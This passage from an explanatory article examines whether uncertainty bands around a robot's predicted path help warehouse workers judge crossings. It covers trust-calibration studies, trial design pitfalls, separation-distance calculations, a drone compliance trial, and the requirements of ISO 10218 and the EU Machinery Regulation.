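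Showing probabilities instead of a set has not clearly helped either. In a second study by Cohen and colleagues, with 20 people per group, those who saw the AI's probabilities solved 60.5 per cent of the visual puzzles. The other groups with AI help solved between 53.5 and about 60 per cent, and the differences could be due to chance. Yet people gave the probabilities the highest average trust rating of the displays that added something to the AI's answer. In a third study, with logic questions, people scored 47.0 per cent with probabilities and 48.5 per cent with the AI's answer alone.

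Hullman and colleagues raise a more basic objection, that there is no single best way to use a conformal set because it doesn't show which of its labels are more likely. A band has the same limitation, since a worker can't tell from its edges whether the robot is more likely to be early or late. Hullman and colleagues also advise against drawing general conclusions from one experiment about which coverage level works best for people. An 80 per cent band that works at one junction may therefore need to be tested again at another.

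### What does not carry over to a moving robot

Cresswell, Sui and colleagues set no time limit for answers, and Zhang and colleagues' participants took about 75 seconds per image, but the worker at the junction has two seconds. Searching a longer set took effort even without a deadline, so a complicated band could easily do more harm than good when time is short.

Participants in Zhang and colleagues' labelling trials lost a 25-cent bonus for a wrong label, but someone who steps in front of a robot at the wrong moment can be injured. Fear of injury might make people study the uncertainty band more carefully, or make them ignore it and wait every time. The labelling trials cannot show which is more likely.

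People can also check labels one by one, while a band covers a continuous stretch of floor. In Cresswell, Sui and colleagues' trial, people did best when the set contained a single label. A band never shrinks to a single point, so the nearest equivalent is probably a band that stays clear of the worker's lane for the whole crossing, which leaves the worker only one answer to consider. The researchers list continuous quantities and time series as subjects for future work. Their photographs also stayed the same whatever people chose, whereas a robot may brake when someone steps out.

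The trials make it plausible that people can use a varying band, but they don't show how many bad crossings it would prevent.

### Testing whether trust follows reliability

To test whether trust is calibrated, engineers have to vary the robot's reliability. Trust and reliance must both fall when the robot becomes less reliable, and should recover when its reliability does. Fike, Wang and Bashir (2026) likewise argue in *Trust and Calibration in AI-Mediated Decision Support Under Conditions of Risk* that people need to adjust their reliance when a system's performance fluctuates.

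In a hypothetical test, the robot keeps to its displayed path on 95 per cent of crossings, then 70 per cent, then 95 per cent again. Nobody tells the workers about the changes. Reliance is how often they cross when the displayed path appears to leave enough time.

| | Robot 95% reliable | Robot 70% reliable | Robot 95% reliable again |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reliance, path alone | 90% | 84% | 76% |
| Trust, path alone (0–100) | 80 | 74 | 65 |
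| Reliance, path with band | 90% | 55% | 88% |
| Trust, path with band (0–100) | 80 | 55 | 78 |

People who see only the predicted path are slow to notice when the robot becomes less reliable, and their trust keeps falling even after it improves. When the display also shows an uncertainty band, their trust and reliance follow the robot's performance. If people reported less trust but crossed the robot's path as often as before, the band would have changed their answers without changing their behavior.

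Average reliance doesn't show whether people can tell good predictions from bad ones. McGuirl and Sarter, in *Supporting Trust Calibration and the Effective Use of Decision Aids*, point out that people who know only a system's overall reliability find it hard to decide when to follow it. The 55 per cent in the table could mean that workers crossed 75 per cent of the time when the robot kept to its predicted path and 8 per cent of the time when it didn't. It could also mean that they crossed 55 per cent of the time in both cases, because they had become more cautious in general but could not tell which predictions were good. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of how researchers measure reliance, uses a definition of appropriate reliance that requires people to make this distinction and act on it.

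Half the workers should start with the less reliable period, so that the engineers can separate its effect from tiredness or practice. In a further period, the engineers should test what happens when the robot becomes less reliable but the band stays narrow. Workers cannot see this failure in the display, so the engineers should count the bad crossings workers make before they stop relying on the display.

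Higher trust in a robot does not by itself show that people decide better. In *Trust in Autonomous Human–Robot Collaboration* (2026), people who worked with a more responsive robot reported an average trust of 67, compared with 39 for those who worked with the control version. Their task accuracy was 66 per cent, compared with 60, a difference that could easily be chance (p = 0.47). The trial therefore gives no good evidence that the extra trust came with better performance, though with only 24 people in the main analysis, it may have been too small to detect a real improvement.

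### Faults that hide a null result

A display may make no difference to people's decisions and still appear successful. These faults make that more likely:

- The trial has no condition without the display, as in the 2026 phone-app study.
- The robot is always equally reliable or its stated confidence is invented, as in the trials by Luo and Schömbs and their colleagues. Any rise in trust can then look like an improvement.
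- Researchers collect ratings but no decisions, as Colley and colleagues did in 2023. Zhang and colleagues' participants were willing to pay an average of $1.70 to $1.84 for displays that had earned them only $0.86 to $0.98 in extra bonuses.
- Everyone uses the new display last, so the benefit of practice looks like a benefit of the display.
- Researchers choose cases that suit the display. *On the Utility of Prediction Sets in Human-AI Teams*, a 2022 study by Babbar and colleagues, reported that sets improved people's performance over a single prediction. Cresswell, Sui and colleagues object that its images included ones chosen because the single prediction was wrong.
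- The band arrives together with something else, such as a warning sound or a slower robot, which may be the real cause of the improvement.
- The analysis combines quiet and busy junctions, so a gain at the quiet ones conceals the lack of one at the busy ones.
- Researchers measure many things and emphasise whichever improved. With 20 unrelated measures and a useless display, there is a 64 per cent chance that at least one will appear statistically significant.

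Engineers can avoid the last of these by naming one main measure in advance. For the junction, missed dangers would be a good choice if they also set a limit on needless waiting, because a display that made people wait every time would otherwise get a perfect score.

The opposite mistake is to conclude that a display has no effect because a small trial found none. A trial with separate groups needs about 64 people in each to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting an effect as large as the one Cresswell, Sui and colleagues found for photographs. If everyone tries both displays and their two scores are moderately correlated, about 34 people in total are enough. If the engineers want to show that a plain path is as good as a band, they should first decide how large a difference would matter, such as two extra missed dangers per 100 crossings, and then collect enough data to rule out a difference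 that large.

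## Putting the display into a workplace

An uncertainty band can help people keep out of a robot's way, but it can't stop the robot if they don't. A worker may be looking at a phone. A headset's battery may run out, or a pallet may hide the floor where the projector draws. Even a well-calibrated 90 per cent band will miss the robot's actual path about one time in ten. The robot has to stop or keep its distance in all these cases, so engineers should first make sure it does with the display switched off.

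### Information and protection

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), known as the Machinery Regulation, defines a safety function as one that serves a protective measure and whose failure could increase a risk. Manufacturers must first design out or reduce hazards, then add protective measures such as guards and automatic stops. The last step, which includes floor displays, is to inform users of the risk that remains.

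Managers can check whether a warehouse relies on its display for protection by considering what would happen if the projector failed. If the junction would then be more dangerous than the risk assessment allows, the display has become a safety function but isn't reliable enough to be one. This could happen gradually, for instance if managers let the robot drive faster because workers can now see it coming.

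According to IBF Solutions, a consultancy, the 2025 standard for industrial robot installations requires a protective stop that by default meets Performance Level d, which permits less than one dangerous failure per million hours. A 90 per cent band is not designed to meet any such limit, so nobody should have to depend on it to avoid injury.

### Computing the separation distance

One common safety function is speed and separation monitoring. Sensors measure the distance between the robot and the nearest person, and the robot slows down or stops before that distance becomes too short for it to stop in time. The shortest permitted distance is the protective separation distance. *LiDAR-Based Maintenance of a Safe Distance* gives a simplified formula, which amounts to

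$$S = (v_r + v_h)\,t_{\text{react}} + \left(\frac{v_r}{2} + v_h\right) t_{\text{stop}} + C + Z$$

Here v_r is the robot's speed towards the person and v_h is the person's speed towards the robot. The robot takes t_react to respond and then t_stop to brake. The second term halves the robot's speed because a robot that brakes evenly averages half its initial speed. C is how far a part of the body can enter the sensor's field before it is detected, and Z allows for errors in the measured positions.

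Suppose the warehouse robot drives at 1.5 metres per second, reacts in 0.2 seconds and brakes to a halt in one second, and that C and Z together come to 0.3 metres. For a walking person, the standard ISO 13855 assumes 1.6 metres per second. The distance is then

$$(1.5 + 1.6)\times 0.2 + (0.75 + 1.6)\times 1.0 + 0.3 = 3.27 \text{ metres}$$

The person's own approach accounts for 1.9 metres of this. If the robot slows to 0.5 metres per second and brakes equally hard, it needs only about 1.3 metres.

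The stopping time has to be the longest that engineers have measured, not the average. *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* (2026) illustrates why with a two-legged robot, whose stopping time depends on its balance and its position in its stride. A wheeled robot's stopping time depends on its load and the floor.

Assuming that people always walk at a constant speed causes needless stops. To avoid these, Parma, Tonola and colleagues (2026) also use the person's acceleration to predict how close the person and a robot arm would get during a worst-case stop (*Embedding ISO 10218 Safety Compliance in Robots via Control Barrier Functions*). The prediction is then part of the safety function, as in Thumm and colleagues' system, so it has to meet much stricter requirements than a prediction that is only displayed on the floor.

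### Why the protective zone and the band should look different

The separation distance defines a protective zone around the robot. A person inside the zone may be too close for the robot to stop in time. The band is only a forecast, and the two can change in opposite directions, as this example shows, using the distances above and band widths from an earlier example:

| | Quiet aisle, 1.5 m/s | Busy junction, 0.5 m/s |
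|---|---|---|
| Half-width of the band two seconds ahead | 9 cm | 45 cm |
| Protective separation distance | 3.3 m | 1.3 m |

In the quiet aisle, the robot's path is easy to predict, so the band showing it is narrow, but the robot is fast and needs a lot of room to stop. A worker who mistook the band for the protective zone would walk up to the band's edge. A worker who mistook the protective zone for a forecast would find the markings exaggerated, because the robot drives over only a small part of the zone.

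The band could be a filled strip and the zone a thin outline that moves with the robot. The zone is probably better left out at the junction, because the robot enforces it without the worker's help. An outline is more useful around a fixed robot arm, where a worker who steps over it stops production.

The safety function can also make the band wrong by slowing the robot. *Data-Driven Configuration of Protective Separation Zones in Collaborative Robot Cells* (2026) describes a robot arm with an inner protective field and an outer warning field. The arm moves at full speed while both are empty, slows steadily as someone comes closer, and stops when they reach the inner field. Suppose the warehouse robot follows the same rule, with boundaries at 3.3 and 5.3 metres. If a worker stands 4.3 metres away, the robot drives at half speed and covers about 1.5 metres in two seconds. A band computed from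 runs through an empty junction would show it 2.6 to 3.4 metres ahead. The prediction software therefore has to include the slowing rule, and engineers should calibrate the band with the fields active and people present.

### The drone trial

The trial by Chang and colleagues gives some reasons why people walk through areas marked for a robot. Twenty university students built a small model from toy bricks while working near a drone. The bricks were in eight bins along the sides of the room, where the drone stopped as if to check the stock.

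The headset divided the floor into 1.5-metre squares, coloured red for the drone, blue for the student and yellow for neither. When a student selected a bin, the system could turn a route to it blue. The researchers told the students to walk only on blue squares but did not explain why particular squares were red.

Half the students shared the floor with the drone. The other half took turns with it, so it waited at its base while they fetched bricks. Partway through, the researchers deliberately made the route back disappear for a minute once the student had reached a certain bin.

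Fifteen students kept to the blue squares throughout. The other five walked back across red and yellow squares, two while sharing the floor and three while taking turns. One explained that they were faster than the drone and could get away before it arrived. Another said they could see that the way was safe, and a third thought the system had a glitch.

Of the 20 students who obeyed, 11 grew impatient or suspected a malfunction and selected "Home" to get a new route. Nine thought the drone had claimed the floor and seven suspected a software problem, but these explanations did not predict who would break the rule.

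All 20 students reported feeling safe, with an average rating of 4.7 out of 5. The ratings were the same whether or not they shared the floor. Four turned their backs on the drone while they built the model. Students who thought the drone was more intelligent checked its position less often.

Chang and colleagues call the 25 per cent rate of non-compliance alarming and see it as evidence of over-trust. With 20 people, the true rate could be anywhere from 9 to 49 per cent. The trap was also unusual, because people had a long wait with no explanation, and those taking turns could see that the drone was parked. Some of the five may have judged the immediate danger correctly, but they could not know when the drone would move again. Workers would face much the same choice whenever a display froze.

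Eleven students wanted to know more about the drone's intentions, priorities or plans, and four wanted a countdown of the waiting time. Showing the planned path with an uncertainty band would provide some of this information. Chang and colleagues caution that people might use such information to choose their own route instead of following the colours.

They recommend briefing people on the robot's abilities and limits, showing them live information, warning them when they leave the permitted area, and training them for moments when the system behaves unexpectedly. For the junction, that training could be a single rule: anyone who sees the strip freeze or disappear should wait until the robot has passed or stopped.

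### What the rules require

The international standard ISO 10218 has two parts, one for industrial robots and one for their installation. Both have had new editions since February 2025. *Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics* (2026) reports that the formulas for separation distance are now in a normative annex, so anyone who claims to follow the standard has to apply them.

The seventh clause of CEN's *Robotics* (2025), the European edition of the second part, covers information for use: signals and warning devices, markings, pictograms, written warnings and an instruction handbook. The handbook must cover subjects including intended use, abnormal situations and applications in which people and robots work together. None of the clause's headings concerns a robot's predicted path or its uncertainty.

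The ISO standard *Robotics — Safety requirements — Part 2* (2025) excludes service robots that the public can access, and hazards from the mobility of robots on mobile platforms or driverless trucks. It therefore suits the robot arm at the gearbox bench, but not the warehouse robot's driving or delivery robots in public hospital corridors.

The European Union's Machinery Regulation covers a wider range of machines and applies from 20 January 2027, when it replaces a directive from 2006. Section 1.1.6(g) of its Annex III requires some machines to communicate their planned actions to operators comprehensibly, including "what it is going to do and why". The duty has several limits:

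- It applies only "where relevant", and only to machines with fully or partially self-evolving behaviour or logic that can operate with varying levels of autonomy. A robot that repeats a fixed program is outside it. The wording leaves some doubt about a robot whose learned model stays the same after installation.
- Operators are the people who install, operate, adjust, maintain, clean, repair or move the machine. The worker with the cart is not one of them.
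- It is one of several ergonomic principles for reducing operators' discomfort, fatigue and stress.
- It does not mention uncertainty. Annex III does require manufacturers to state uncertainty for noise and vibration figures, but this refers to the accuracy of the measurements.

A clear display of the planned path could therefore help a manufacturer meet this duty, but the duty does not require an uncertainty band. Another section requires that information for controlling a machine not overload the operator, which is a reason to leave the band out where it wouldn't change a decision.

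Following ISO 10218 is not enough to show that a robot meets the new duty, because the table in the European edition matches its clauses to the 2006 directive rather than the new Regulation.

For autonomous mobile machines, the Regulation also requires a supervisory function where relevant. This function must give the supervisor a complete and accurate view of the machine's operation and movement, and alert them when a dangerous situation exists or is imminent. The supervisor may only stop the machine, start it or move it to a safe position. The operator in the earlier example sends a hospital robot along a new route, which may go beyond these commands, so the manufacturer would have to check how the Regulation treats it. The robot must still perform its safety functions by itself while someone supervises it.

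An amendment published by the Council of the European Union (2026) requires the European Commission to add rules for high-risk AI to Annex III, and these must apply by 2 August 2028. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026) reports that the amendment entered into force on 27 July 2026. The content of the new rules is not yet settled, but they will probably matter more for AI that detects people than for a display that only informs them.

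### Checks while the display is in use

Engineers should first test how the robot stops with the display switched off. COVR's *Test Robot Arm for Maintaining a Safe Distance to Humans* (2021) describes a suitable measurement for robot arms, the distance left between the arm and an object representing a person after a full stop. They should repeat the test whenever the load, speed, floor or control software changes. The figures in the checks below are illustrative.

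If the strip lags behind the robot, it keeps moving for a moment after the robot has stopped. When the robot is travelling at 1.5 metres per second, a delay of 0.2 seconds puts the strip 30 centimetres out of place. To measure the delay, an engineer can film the robot and the strip together during hard braking. At 60 frames per second, a delay of 0.2 seconds appears as a gap of 12 frames between the robot stopping and the strip stopping. The software can compensate for a constant delay by drawing the strip slightly further ahead, but a varying delay requires a wider band.

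A frozen strip is more dangerous than a late one because it looks valid. The display should therefore switch itself off after half a second without new data. A lamp beside the projector can show whether the display is working, so that workers don't assume the aisle is empty when the display has failed.

Misplaced graphics are easiest to see when the robot is standing still, because its drawn outline no longer matches its real position. If somebody knocks a projector four metres above the floor by one degree, its picture shifts by about 7 centimetres. At the start of each shift, a supervisor can compare a projected cross with a painted one. Each headset wearer needs to make the same comparison and repeat it during the shift, because the graphics can drift. If the crosses are further apart than the band allows for, someone has to realign the device before anyone uses it.

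A change of layout or software can make the band wrong without any visible fault. The robot should log its actual position alongside each predicted interval, so that engineers can compare coverage at each junction before and after a change. If a band has 90 per cent coverage, the robot has only about a 1 per cent chance of leaving it on 11 or more of 50 independent runs. That many exits are a good reason to hide the band and recalibrate it. After a major change, such as new racks or a new route planner, the engineers should hide and recalibrate the band without waiting for exits to accumulate.

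They also need to know when the software changed. The Machinery Regulation requires machines to identify the software needed for safe operation and to record modifications to installed software. This record can help them work out when a drop in coverage began. A new layout may change where people stand, so the safety fields need checking too. The system in *Data-Driven Configuration of Protective Separation Zones in Collaborative Robot Cells* tracks people with cameras, builds heat maps of where they spend time and proposes new fields for the robot.

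Engineers can look for habituation by checking whether workers still respond to the width of the band. Suppose that in the first month, workers cross in front of the robot 70 per cent of the time when the band is narrow and 20 per cent when it is wide. If the figures six months later are 75 and 60 per cent, the workers are making much less use of the width. More automatic stops at the junction would be another sign. Before changing the display, the engineers should check whether a wide band still predicts changes of plan, because workers are right to ignore one that doesn't. If it does, showing the strip only when someone is close enough to need it may help keep it noticeable. Chang and colleagues' trial lasted half an hour at most, so it can't show how quickly people stop paying attention over weeks of work.

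Headset displays also leave out visitors, cleaners and anyone whose headset battery is flat. The problem may show when one person waits for a robot that a colleague beside them hasn't noticed, or when most automatic stops involve people without headsets. The robot should never drive faster or closer to people on the assumption that they can see its path. A lamp or a projected line can give everyone the most important information. Somebody should also regularly walk the whole route without a headset to check that the robot slows and stops as it should.
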